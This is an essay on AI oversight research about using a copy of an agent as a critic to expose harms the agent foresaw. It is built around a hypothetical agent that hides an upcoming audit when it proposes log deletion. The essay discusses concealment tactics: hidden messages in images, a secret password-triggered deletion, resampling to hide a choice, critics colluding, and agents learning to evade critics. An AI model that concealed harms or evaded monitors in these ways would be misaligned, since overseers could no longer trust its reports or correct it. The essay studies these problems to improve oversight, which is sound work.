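# Using a copy of an AI agent as a critic to reveal consequences the agent foresaw

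## The proposal to have a second copy look for flaws

Language models now work as agents, reading files and running commands over many steps while a person or another program checks the results. An agent may foresee that its action will have a consequence the checker would object to, and not report it. One proposed remedy is to run a second copy of the same model as a critic, which is rewarded for pointing out flaws in what the agent proposes. The hope is that a critic as capable as the agent can notice whatever the agent noticed, and that the reward will lead it to report the flaws it finds.

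### Weights, contexts and rewards

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it continues any text it receives. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one session to the next. The context is the text available to the model in a particular session. For an agent, this includes much more than the user's request. Anthropic's *best practices* page for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, counts every message, every file the model reads and the output of every command. An instance is one run of a model with its own context. Two instances of the same model share weights, and therefore whatever general knowledge and habits came from training, but not what each has read or reasoned during its own session.

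Developers adjust a model's weights partly by rewarding its outputs. Each output receives a score, and an algorithm changes the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks a program can do the scoring, for instance by running tests on code. For most others the score comes from human judgement, usually through a second model that has learned to predict which outputs people prefer. The overseer is the person or system that reads the output and sets the reward. It can't penalize a flaw it doesn't see, so an output with a well-hidden flaw gets the same reward as one with no flaw.

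### A cloud bill and an audit

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud costs. The agent finds that the company keeps its system logs, the automatic records of who did what on its servers, for a year, and it proposes keeping them for only thirty days. The change would save money immediately and cause no problems that anyone would notice this month. But the agent has also read a notice that auditors will come in six months and ask for a full year of logs. While choosing its proposal, the agent works out that most of those logs will be gone and the company will fail the audit. It tells the overseer about the savings without mentioning the audit.

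The failed audit is a foreseen consequence, meaning an effect the agent represented while choosing its action, whether or not it wrote the effect down. It is also a concealed consequence, because the overseer would want to know about it and the agent left it out. Neither term implies malice. If, during training, overseers tended to reject proposals that came with bad news, then training rewarded leaving it out, and the agent may do so out of habit.

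*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. A system makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. A system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, where "knowingly" is broad enough to cover a bias instilled by training. The agent in the example is misaligned in this sense, if only in a small way, because it had seen the auditors' notice; otherwise it would have made a mistake. The second copy is supposed to expose this kind of misalignment.

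### How the check works

The proposal has five steps.

1. The agent receives the task and produces an action, with whatever explanation it gives. Here it proposes thirty days of logs and states the saving.
2. A second instance of the same model, the critic, receives the action and an instruction to look for flaws.
3. The critic writes a critique for the overseer. The critique that the designers hope for would say that the company needs a year of logs for an audit in six months.
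4. The overseer reads the action and the critique, checks what it can, and rates the action.
5. The training algorithm rewards both instances. The agent's reward follows the rating. The critic's reward rises when it has pointed to a flaw that the overseer accepts, though designs differ on the exact rule.

Over many tasks, the critic should get better at finding flaws that matter to the overseer. The agent loses reward when the critic reveals harms that the agent concealed, so it should stop proposing such actions or disclose the harms itself.

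The same arrangement can also be used after training, when the critique helps someone decide whether to allow a live action. A related commercial system is already in use. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several model reviewers examine nearly every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at the company, and the share that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. A human still decides whether to approve each one. The system looks for bugs, and the rise in comments doesn't measure how often a reviewer reports something that the model writing the code had noticed but disregarded.

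### From informed oversight to two competing copies

The researcher Paul Christiano described the underlying problem in blog posts in 2016. He argued that an overseer who rewards a capable system needs to know what the system knows about its own action, since otherwise the system can learn to produce actions that merely look good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned the search for flaws into a game. The paper starts with tasks that people can demonstrate themselves, then moves to tasks they cannot perform but can still judge, such as a robot's backflip. In still harder tasks, the flaw may be too subtle for a person to detect, so one could train a system both to give answers and to point out flaws in answers. A claimed flaw may itself be wrong, so someone must be able to answer it, and the exchange becomes a debate.

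In this zero-sum debate game, two agents see a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks a winner. Both agents can run on the same weights, which keeps them evenly matched. Irving and colleagues also considered harmful proposals. If one debater constructs an answer with bad consequences, the other can warn the judge while most of the answer stays hidden. For a system that acts in the world, they envision one debate for each action. The method depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they leave it to experiments to determine where this is true.

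In their own small experiment, two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed single pixels to a weak classifier, which served as judge. The judge was 59.4% accurate with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% accurate when the six pixels came from the game. The experimenters assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, and a search algorithm chose the moves, so the result shows that honesty had an advantage in that game but not whether a trained model would volunteer what it knows.

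The DeepMind paper, by Shah and colleagues, applies the idea to present-day language models. It describes two copies of a model, each optimised to point out flaws in the other's outputs to a human judge. If one copy slips in a flaw that the judge would miss, the other should ideally explain it, so that the judge can penalise the first. This is the paper's main example of what it calls amplified oversight, which aims for feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. Competition between the copies serves this aim because a copy whose answer falls short of its best knowledge risks having its opponent point this out and win.

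The proposal's example is a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. A second model trained to find flaws in contracts could direct them to a few lines, and they could quickly judge for themselves whether those lines defeat the client's purpose.

Shah and colleagues present this as a research agenda and acknowledge that much of it is unsettled. Amplified oversight addresses only one source of misalignment, a reward that fails to capture what the designers wanted. It does not by itself prevent a model from pursuing some other goal in situations unlike its training. Even for the problem it addresses, it works only if lies are easier to refute than to sustain, and this condition can fail in known ways. For example, a dishonest debater can split a claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is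 false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater then cannot point to a specific error.

The reviewed experiments, from 2022 to 2024, had mixed results. Most used a reading-comprehension task in which the debaters had the whole text and the judge saw only short quotations. In two early studies with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later one, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 replaced them. In another study, training models to debate raised accuracy by about 4%. When the judge was a weaker language model with the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly. These results are old relative to the models now in use, and they concern answers to questions more than the consequences of actions.

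Another limit is that human raters tire, favour what agrees with their own views, and may defer to a persuasive explanation without checking it. It may also be impossible to put some of a model's reasons into words, for example when they rest on statistical patterns across a large body of data. The reason in the log example is easy to state, since one sentence about the audit would be enough. The paper also raises the possibility that a model set to check another might deliberately let bad behaviour pass.

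### What the second copy reads, and how it is trained

"A second copy" can mean several arrangements, which differ in what the critic has read and whether it still has the same weights as the agent.

| Arrangement | What it has to go on | In the log example |
|---|---|---|
| Review in the same conversation | The agent's whole context, including its own proposal | The auditors' notice is in view |
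| Copy in a fresh context | The action and the review instructions, sometimes also the original request | The notice is absent unless someone supplies it |
| Copy trained further as a critic | Whatever the designers supply, read with changed weights | It depends on the material, and on what training taught it to look for |
| Copy that also sees the agent's reasoning | The action and a record of how the agent arrived at it | The audit is in view if the record mentions it |

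When a model reviews its action in the same conversation, there is strictly no second instance, because the model continues from its own earlier text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) distinguishes two forms of this review: the model rates the action either within the response that produced it or in the next turn, when the user asks for a rating. The paper compares both with a new context in which the action appears in a user's message. This comparison matters because a model may be more lenient towards an action that the conversation presents as its own.

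A fresh context removes that history. According to Anthropic, a reviewer of this kind in Claude Code sees only the change and the criteria it receives, not the reasoning that led to the change. It is less clear how much this improves ordinary review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under different conditions. Reviewers in a fresh session with only the finished text scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its findings are correct. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%. The difference was not statistically significant once Song had excluded a run with unverifiable records. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) reuses the data and also finds no significant difference. It notes that the two conditions differed in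 more than the conversation, because the reviewer in the fresh session could not see the original request either. This is one small study, and because Song planted the errors, it provides evidence about finding flaws in general but hardly any about finding flaws that the author model had foreseen.

A critic that starts as a copy of the agent diverges from it with further training. Developers can train it on critiques that people have written, or reward it for critiques that overseers find useful. In debate by self-play, however, one set of weights learns both roles, so the two sides remain copies of each other throughout training.

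Access to the agent's reasoning can mean reading the notes the agent writes to itself before it acts, which may or may not mention the audit. It can also mean seeing the agent's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it produces text. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater the other's activations. They expect this to make an intentional lie trivial to discover, although the critic would still have to convince the judge that the agent lied. They did not test the idea.

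### The claim and its four conditions

An agent may foresee a consequence that the overseer would want to know about but not mention it. The claim examined here is that a second instance of the same model, rewarded for pointing out flaws, will then tell the overseer about that consequence, and that the overseer will take it into account.

This doesn't cover harms that the agent failed to foresee. But a critic that is good at finding flaws isn't enough, because it could list ten real defects in the log proposal and still omit the audit. A long list is also weak evidence. Anthropic warns users that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

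For the claim to hold, four things must be true together:

1. The critic can arrive at the harm. Its weights and the material before it must be enough to lead it to the failed audit, and a copy that has never seen the auditors' notice may lack the one fact it needs.
2. The critic can state the harm so that the overseer believes it. A vague remark that deleting logs carries risks would probably not stop the change.
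3. The critic's reward favours saying so. Naming the audit must earn it more than silence would, and more than some easier or more striking complaint.
4. Training has in fact produced a critic that acts on that reward. The rule by which developers hand out rewards is one thing and the behaviour that the weights end up producing is another, so a critic may stay silent about the audit even where speaking up would pay.

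## What a copy knows of the agent's foresight

A copy has the same weights as the agent, so it has the same general knowledge. But an agent also learns things about a particular action while choosing it, and a copy that sees only the finished action may never learn them. Whether the critic can predict the failed audit depends on whether the agent foresaw it from general knowledge or from something it learned while choosing the action.

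### Where foresight can lie

Some of what the agent foresaw in the log example came from its training. Any capable model learns that companies keep logs partly for auditors and investigators, and that deleted logs are difficult or impossible to recover. The copy has the same weights, so it knows this too. From the proposal alone, it could warn that someone may need the older logs and recommend asking before deleting them.

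Without the auditors' notice in its context, the critic could not identify the audit, however intelligent it was, because the proposal would read the same if no audit were coming. Developers can fix this by giving the critic the files that the agent read, but for a long session this is a lot of text. If the agent selects the files, it can leave out the notice.

The agent also had to infer the missing logs from the notice, which a copy with the notice and the proposal can do in one step. Other reasoning is harder to repeat. If the agent traced a chain of settings through a large configuration and found that the deletion job also clears the backups, a copy with the same files might find this too, but only if it looks in the same place.

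An agent may also search by trying many actions before it proposes one. Suppose it tests forty ways of cutting the bill on a trial version of the company's system, and in one test the billing records disappear along with the logs. To learn what the agent observed, the critic needs either the record of that test or the means to run it again. Without the record, it also has to guess which test is worth running.

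A copy with the same weights and context as the agent can still produce different outputs, because language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. A random choice can also be part of the action itself. For example, the agent might propose to keep full logs for a randomly chosen tenth of the servers, but redraw the sample until it omits a server with an embarrassing record. The final list looks like any other random list, so the critic cannot tell how many others the agent discarded.

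### The informed oversight problem

In posts from 2016, Christiano called the general difficulty the informed oversight problem. If the overseer knew everything relevant that the agent knew, the agent could not find an action that it knew to be worse than the overseer's rating suggested. But while choosing an action, the agent in effect makes logical observations, meaning that it learns things by calculating, without new information from outside. An equally capable evaluator could have made the same calculations but has no particular reason to have done so.

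*Informed oversight* (jessicat, LessWrong, 2016) gives a more formal version. An agent A produces an action y, and an overseer B gives it the reward B(y), but B cares about U(y), the action's true value. Suppose B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot predict any error in it. Then, from A's point of view, seeking a high rating is the same as seeking a high true value. This condition is difficult to meet even when B is smarter than A, because A may think of things while selecting y that B does not. In the log example, the agent can predict that the overseer's rating is too high, because it has thought about the audit and the overseer has not.

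Christiano's example was an agent meant to produce original art. The overseer may be unable to judge a painting without knowing which existing works it drew on. If the agent looked up pictures during the session, the overseer can check the record of what it looked at. Christiano considered it much harder to deal with an agent whose weights had memorised properties of particular works, because the overseer would need new techniques to extract that information. A copy of the agent can help here because it has memorised the same works, so it has a fair chance of recognising the source when it sees the painting. The copy is at a disadvantage if the agent took its idea from an obscure picture it found online, and a record of the agent's browsing would then help more than a copy.

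The wiki entry adds some cases that are further from ordinary work but easier to analyse. In one, the agent works on a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions, and the overseer values a partly filled grid if it is consistent with some full solution. The agent solves the whole puzzle but hands in only part of its answer, so it knows that a completion exists. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will most likely find a different solution, which doesn't show whether the agent's entries can be completed. This matters mainly for grids much larger than those in newspapers, where taking the agent's entries as fixed and searching for a completion could take too long. On a newspaper-sized grid, a computer could do that search almost instantly.

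In another case, the overseer wants cat pictures without hidden messages, but an agent can hide a message in the fine detail of an image so that it looks like any other. An overseer who cannot tell which pictures contain messages has to give both kinds the same score, and so either rewards pictures with hidden messages or fails to reward pictures without them.

To isolate the difficulty, jessicat replaces the pictures with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The example is SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the overseer values strings that come from inputs beginning with 111. The agent can choose such an input and calculate the result, but an overseer who sees only the result can't tell where it came from. In the reverse version, which is closer to the problem of concealed harm, the overseer values strings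 that do not come from any short input of this kind, and the agent is supposed to produce one at random. An agent that did use a forbidden input could prove it by revealing the input but would have no reason to, and an honest agent has no such input to reveal. A critic's failure to object to a string is therefore almost no evidence that the string is safe.

In these cases the overseer fails despite being smarter than the agent. A copy is only as smart as the agent, so we can't expect it to do better through ability alone.

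### The factors of 10,403

Multiplication shows how the gap between agent and copy depends on how much the copy has to search. An agent that multiplies 101 by 103 to get 10,403 already has both factors. A copy given only the product must look for them, but if it tries the prime numbers in order, it reaches 101 on the twenty-sixth attempt. If the agent instead multiplies two 300-digit primes, a calculating program still gives it the product in a moment. No published method would let an ordinary computer recover those factors in a practical amount of time. The copy is as good at arithmetic as the agent in both cases, but it lacks the factors the agent started with.

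*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, makes the same point about people. If a person writes a text and encrypts it, an identical person who sees only the encrypted version would take exponentially long to work out the original text.

An agent could use a one-way function to hide a real harm. It might write a maintenance script that deletes all logs on receiving a certain password, and store only the function's output for that password in the script. The critic could not recover the password, but it could read the script, notice that a secret input triggers a deletion, and object. Cryptographic examples like this show that a copy cannot always rederive what the agent knew. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, where the critic could report the elaborate concealment itself.

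One response is to accept that the critic will rarely succeed and to make the penalty very large when it does. Saunders develops this idea in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, with a penalty that grows as the chance of detection shrinks. He assumes that the designers can describe a set of possible hints, at least one of which would expose the concealment. For 10,403, the set could be the twenty-six primes up to 101. A critic that tests one of them at random has a 1 in 26 chance of finding a factor, so a penalty of more than 26 times the agent's gain from concealment would make concealment a net loss on average. For the product of two 300-digit primes, the chance is around one in 10 to the power of 297.

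At such odds the critic would never find a factor during training, so the agent would never experience the penalty. The agent would have to understand the rule and be deterred by it in advance, which is why Saunders also has to assume that the agent correctly models the modified reward. The method looks more usable when there are few possible hints, but then a critic could often just try them all.

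### Selection of the action

An agent usually chooses its proposed action from many it has considered, often because it noticed something special about that action. As a result, the agent tends to know more about the proposed action than the critic does, even though the two would be equally well informed about an action chosen by someone else.

Suppose that an instance of the model notices a particular side effect one time in twenty when it examines a certain kind of proposal. If noticing it did not influence what the agent proposed, the agent and the critic would be equally likely to know of it. But the side effect may be what makes the proposal attractive, for instance because it delays a cost until after the overseer measures the savings. If the agent makes the proposal only when it has noticed the side effect, then it knows of the side effect every time it makes the proposal, while the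 critic still notices it one time in twenty. The overseer would need fourteen independent critics for a better than even chance that at least one notices it, and forty-five for a 90% chance.

The 2021 report has an example with two people who have the same understanding of the world. An operator controls a security system and tries to fool an observer, who watches through a camera. The camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer, looking for signs of tampering, thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that all is well. Christiano and colleagues attribute the operator's advantage to having chosen the action to produce a particular effect.

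If the observer thought of three vulnerabilities at random, the chance of including number 9 would be 3%. A copy of the agent should do better, because it will tend to think of the same things first. This gives it an advantage over a different model of equal ability. The advantage is largest for obvious ideas and smallest for ideas that the agent reached only after a long or unusual search. Training could also erode it. If the agent loses reward each time the critic finds the harm, the harmful proposals that survive training will be those whose harms the critic tends to miss.

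### Letting the critic see the agent's computation

The observer in the example needs very little help. According to the report, the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it, because the two share all the relevant concepts. The same should be true of an agent and its copy, so a note reading "check what the auditors have asked for" might be enough help for the copy.

One option is to give the critic access to the agent's thought processes along with its action. jessicat describes this as an attempted solution to the informed oversight problem, since a critic with all the agent's information could estimate the action's value as well as the agent can. But the critic would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and jessicat would like a method that depends less on such knowledge.

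Christiano had raised a related objection. An agent's internal representations develop because they help it with its own task, and nothing in its training makes them easy for another model to explain. He had in mind a separate explainer model, which would have to learn what the agent's activations meant without the agent's training in using them, and might learn this only in part.

A copy avoids much of this because it has the same weights as the agent, so it can use the agent's activations without decoding them. If the developers save the state of the agent's computation and let the copy continue from there, the copy will process it just as the agent would have. But this is equivalent to asking the agent another question in the same conversation. The critic becomes less independent as it shares more of the agent's computation.

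The objection still applies in part to a copy. If the agent relies on a statistical pattern that it cannot put into words, its copy would respond to the same pattern and be equally unable to describe it. Further training as a critic might help the copy describe such patterns, but it also changes the copy's weights. The more they change, the less the critic can rely on sharing the agent's internal code.

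Written reasoning is easier to use than activations because any capable model can read it, but it may leave out what mattered. Christiano also considered rewarding the agent for an informative explanation in addition to the overseer's approval. Saunders notes a weakness of this idea in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, which is that a good explanation can lower the approval.

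### Knowing everything the agent knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano later tried to define what it would take for an overseer to be better informed than the system it oversees. He defines the overseer's beliefs as the answers it gives when asked, but he counts as the system's beliefs anything one could reasonably ascribe to it, whether or not it would report them. For example, one could infer a chess program's beliefs from its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. One could also infer a program's beliefs from what its output depends on. If a program returns 1 for the number 113,327 and would have returned 0 had that number not been prime, then in some sense the program knows that the number is prime.

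This difference suits the question because the agent counts as knowing a consequence it foresaw even without mentioning it, but the critic's knowledge helps the overseer only if the critic states it in an answer.

The definition compares two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of an onlooker. Write E for the onlooker's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those of the system it oversees. The overseer's beliefs dominate if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple statement Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

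E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

In words, the onlooker goes on trusting the overseer's beliefs, whatever it learns about the two sets of beliefs. In the log example, the critic takes the overseer's place, and X is 1 if the company fails the audit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has read the notice and puts the chance of failure at 95%, while a critic without the notice puts it at 10%. For the critic to dominate, an onlooker who hears both figures would have to settle on 10%, which would not be sensible because the agent has evidence that the critic lacks. If the critic also has the notice and arrives at 95%, the onlooker loses nothing on this question by listening to the critic alone.

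Christiano wanted an overseer that would pass this test on every question, for any computation somewhat simpler than itself. One of his practical candidates was debate in which the debaters train jointly with the network they examine. He also considered letting the debaters share that network's weights and activations throughout its training, which is close to using a copy with full access as the critic. He thought none of his practical candidates would plausibly meet the standard without an additional mechanism, and he left open whether sharing weights would let real debaters do what perfect debaters could do in theory.

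He worried most about reasoning that works without anyone being able to explain why. One of his examples is a program that searches for a large table of numbers satisfying certain constraints and uses it to forecast whether the stock market will rise. Each row corresponds to some uncertain proposition about the world. Because the program forecasts well, the table presumably contains real information. But finding an argument for why the method works might be much harder than finding the method was, and a comprehensible argument might be much longer than the program. A copy of this program would produce the same table and would be no better able to explain what the rows refer to.

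### Eliciting latent knowledge

The 2021 report describes a problem that remains even when the system answering questions has direct access to the knowledge. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos they like. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it. The report calls this latent knowledge.

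The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output on the same network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope its answers stay truthful in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues argue that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal representation of what happened into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree whenever people can see what happened, and differ when the tampering is good enough to fool them. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

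Christiano and colleagues then look for training data that would separate the two. In the camera example, the operator could supply the answers, and a reporter that merely imitates the observer would get some of them wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities, would pass training and still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands, such as one that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The researchers next suppose that AI assistants, trained by debate or similar methods, have honestly taught people as much as they can. They conclude that even this would not be enough in the worst case. A trained network might have learned things that no assistant could teach people with comparable resources, or its picture of the world might have no parts that correspond to "diamond" or "robber".

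They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They don't estimate how often such situations would occur, so their argument doesn't predict that a critic would fail to report harms in typical use.

The argument applies only partly to a critic that is a copy of the agent. The copy shares the agent's picture of the world, however strange, so it has no difficulty understanding what the agent understood. But it still has to tell a human overseer, and its training depends on which criticisms overseers accept. It could do well in that training by learning which flaws a careful person would find, which is the human simulator's strategy. In the log example this would do no damage, because a careful person with the auditors' notice would see the problem, so an honest critic and a simulator would both report it. Their reports would differ if people could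 not confirm a harm even after hearing about it.

### Which harms a copy should be able to rederive

A copy should be able to rederive a harm if it has the facts that imply the harm and a competent reader would think to connect them. For many everyday harms, such as those from making a folder of customer records public or adding a discount rule that loses money on large orders, the copy needs only the change itself and the general knowledge in its weights. It should also be able to rederive harms that depend on local facts, such as a contract or a deadline, if it receives the relevant documents. These have to come from a record that the agent doesn't control, because otherwise the agent may omit the document that reveals the harm.

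Even with the facts, a critic is less likely to identify the consequence the agent foresaw if it has to pick the right consideration out of very many. More time and more critics should help if there are hundreds of possibilities, and a brief record of the agent's reasoning would help more. If the agent learned of the harm from a test, the critic needs the result or permission to run the test again.

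A copy is unlikely to rederive a harm that depends on a secret the agent chose at random, on samples it drew and discarded, or on a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. At best, the copy may notice that the action contains something it can't account for. But if the agent recognised a harm only through a pattern it cannot put into words, the copy may well recognise that harm too. It could then give the action a low rating, but it would have trouble telling the overseer why.

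## What a reward for finding flaws teaches the critic and the agent

A critic that can predict the company will fail its audit may still not say so unless training has rewarded such reports. It would be simpler to drop the critic and reward the agent for disclosing what it foresaw, but the agent loses approval when it discloses bad news.

### Paying the agent to disclose

In his 2016 posts, Christiano considered a reward of the form

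reward = approval + λ × information.

Approval is the overseer's rating of the action, information is how much the overseer learns from the agent's explanation, and λ is the weight on information.

Suppose the proposal to delete the logs earns an approval of 1 if the overseer hears only about the savings and 0 if the agent also mentions the audit. Mentioning it counts as one unit of information. A safe alternative, such as moving older logs to cheaper storage, earns 0.6 because it saves less, and there is nothing to disclose about it. The agent then has three options:

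- propose the deletion and stay silent, for a reward of 1;
- propose the deletion and disclose the audit, for a reward of λ;
- propose the cheaper storage, for a reward of 0.6.

If λ is less than 1, the agent gets the most reward by staying silent. If λ is greater than 1, it gets the most reward by proposing the deletion, because it then has something bad to disclose. No value of λ makes the safe alternative the best choice.

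Saunders looks for a solution that keeps a single agent. The overseer would rate each action before reading its explanation, but would remember the explanations from earlier tasks. The agent would get credit only for information the overseer could not have worked out from those. In the log example, the agent earns 1 + λ the first time it proposes the deletion and explains the audit. The next time, the overseer already knows to ask about audits, so the deletion earns nothing and the agent does better by choosing the safe alternative. This works only if explanations carry over to similar actions. Saunders also points out that the agent gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. There may also be a period when the agent can already carry out a deceptive strategy but can't yet explain it.

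Using a second instance as the critic removes the conflict without relying on the overseer's memory. The overseer rewards the critic for the information it provides, and rewards the agent based on how much the overseer approves of the action after reading the critique. If the critic mentions the audit, the agent earns 0 for the deletion and 0.6 for the cheaper storage. The critic loses no reward when approval falls, so it has no incentive to withhold the information.

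But the agent now gains by choosing harms that the critic will miss. The overseer also rewards the critic for any criticism the overseer accepts, which may be neither true nor important. Two copies might also learn not to criticize each other, which is one reason designers often make the reward zero-sum.

### How likely exposure has to be

Suppose a harmful action earns the agent 1 if the overseer approves it and −L if the critic exposes it, while a safe action earns s. If the chance of exposure is p, the harmful action earns on average

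(1 − p) − pL = 1 − p(1 + L).

The agent therefore prefers the safe action when

p > (1 − s)/(1 + L).

With s = 0.6, the critic has to expose the harm more than 40% of the time if the agent only loses its reward when exposed (L = 0). The figure falls to 20% with L = 1 and to 10% with L = 3. So a critic that misses most harms can still change the agent's behaviour if the penalty for exposure is large enough.

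The chance p is the probability that the critic thinks of the harm and states it, and that the overseer believes it. If each of these happens half the time, given that the previous ones have happened, p is 12.5%, which is enough to deter the agent at L = 3 but not at L = 1. If the critic notices a side effect only one time in twenty, deterring the agent would require a penalty of more than 7, even if the critic always reported what it noticed and the overseer always believed it.

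Large penalties become a problem when the critic persuades the overseer of flaws that do not exist. Suppose this happens one in ten times the agent takes the safe action, and the agent then receives the full penalty. At L = 3, the safe action earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.24 on average. This makes the harmful action more attractive, so the chance of exposure needed to deter it rises from 0.10 to 0.19.

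| Penalty L | Exposure needed, no false flaws | Exposure needed, false flaws in 10% of safe actions | Average reward of the safe action with false flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.36 |

With false flaws, the chance of exposure needed to deter the agent falls toward 10% as the penalty grows, but never below it. If the critic exposes the harm only 5% of the time, no penalty will deter the agent.

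This assumes that false flaws affect only the safe action. If the critic is equally likely to invent a flaw in the harmful action whenever it misses the real one, the false flaws cancel out when the two actions are compared, and the lower thresholds apply again. But the safe action still loses value. At L = 9 its value is negative, so an agent that can decline the task would prefer to.

### Penalties that grow as detection becomes less likely

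The same inequality shows how large the penalty must be for a given chance of exposure. With s = 0.6, L must exceed 39 if the critic exposes the harm one time in a hundred, and 399 if it does so one time in a thousand.

Saunders bases his proposed penalty on this reasoning, and quotes Jeremy Bentham's 1789 argument that a punishment should grow as it becomes less certain. He wants any action the agent knows is forbidden to earn less than zero on average, which in the notation above requires L > (1 − p)/p.

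His example is an agent that writes a critical analysis using a library so large that the overseer can compare the text with only a few of the books. If the overseer picks ten of 10,000 books at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one the agent copied from. A penalty of 1,000 would then make copying a loss on average.

An agent that is unsure whether its text resembles some book will be too cautious. It may write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, because so many books discuss Shakespeare that it might repeat one by accident. It will also prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden, which makes oversight harder.

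To set the penalty, the overseer also has to know the chance of detection, which Saunders admits is not easy to derive. He suggests using an estimate that is certain not to be too high. This would still deter the agent, but would only partly remove its excess caution. If the hints that help the overseer can be any text, some might persuade it that safe actions are forbidden. With a penalty of 1,000, one such error in a thousand checks lowers the safe action's average reward by 1, which is more than the 0.6 it earns.

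### What else the rewards can teach

Suppose the critic gains 1 for each flaw the overseer accepts and loses c for each one the overseer rejects. Reporting a flaw then raises the critic's expected reward when the chance of acceptance exceeds c/(1 + c). If c is zero, the critic gains by reporting any flaw the overseer might accept, however trivial or doubtful.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related failure. Researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. They first measured the resemblance by recall, the share of the human critics' points that the model's critiques also contained. The model learned to write too many critiques, which raised its training reward but worsened its benchmark performance. The researchers then switched to F1, which also counts how many of the model's points are correct. After longer training,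 the model began repeating identical critiques, so the researchers had to change the scoring instructions to check for repetition.

A penalty for rejected criticisms would discourage padding. But with c = 1, the critic would score better by staying silent about any flaw that has less than an even chance of acceptance. That could include the audit, if the notice is ambiguous and the overseer would probably dismiss the warning. Designers could give more weight to serious flaws. If an accepted warning about the audit earned 5, the critic would benefit from giving it whenever its chance of acceptance was above one in six. But the critic would then also gain by making small flaws sound serious.

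Overseers tend to favour what agrees with their own views, so what persuades them can also differ from what is true. An overseer who is sure that nobody reads old logs may reject a true warning about them and accept a false one about something they already fear. Irving and colleagues admit that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive, but they hope that an opponent will answer misleading claims.

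Their holiday example shows why a reply can matter. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason. When a critic comments once and the agent can't reply, the overseer could make the same mistake unless it can check the criticism itself.

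Harms that the critic tends to miss can survive training. With the same numbers and L = 3, a harmful action that the critic exposes 30% of the time earns −0.2 on average, so training discourages it. One that the critic exposes 5% of the time earns 0.8, more than the safe action's 0.6. As training removes the first kind and leaves the second, the critic reports fewer harms, and the overseer may take this as a sign that the agent has become safe.

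*RLAC* (2025) gives evidence that a model can learn to escape a critic's detection without improving its work. It trained a model to write programs against a critic that proposed tests. When the critic stayed fixed, its tests became small variations on earlier ones, and the model avoided being caught by simplifying or cutting its output instead of fixing the bugs. Training the critic alongside the model, with an external check on the critic's claims, raised the share of programs that were correct on the first attempt from 92.1% to 93.3%. The gain is small, and the flaws were ordinary bugs that a test can reveal, not consequences the model had foreseen.

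Irving and colleagues describe another way joint training could go wrong. Once both sides have learned to be honest, they get little practice in pointing out lies and may forget how. One of them can then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles but isn't guaranteed to.

### When refuting a lie is easy

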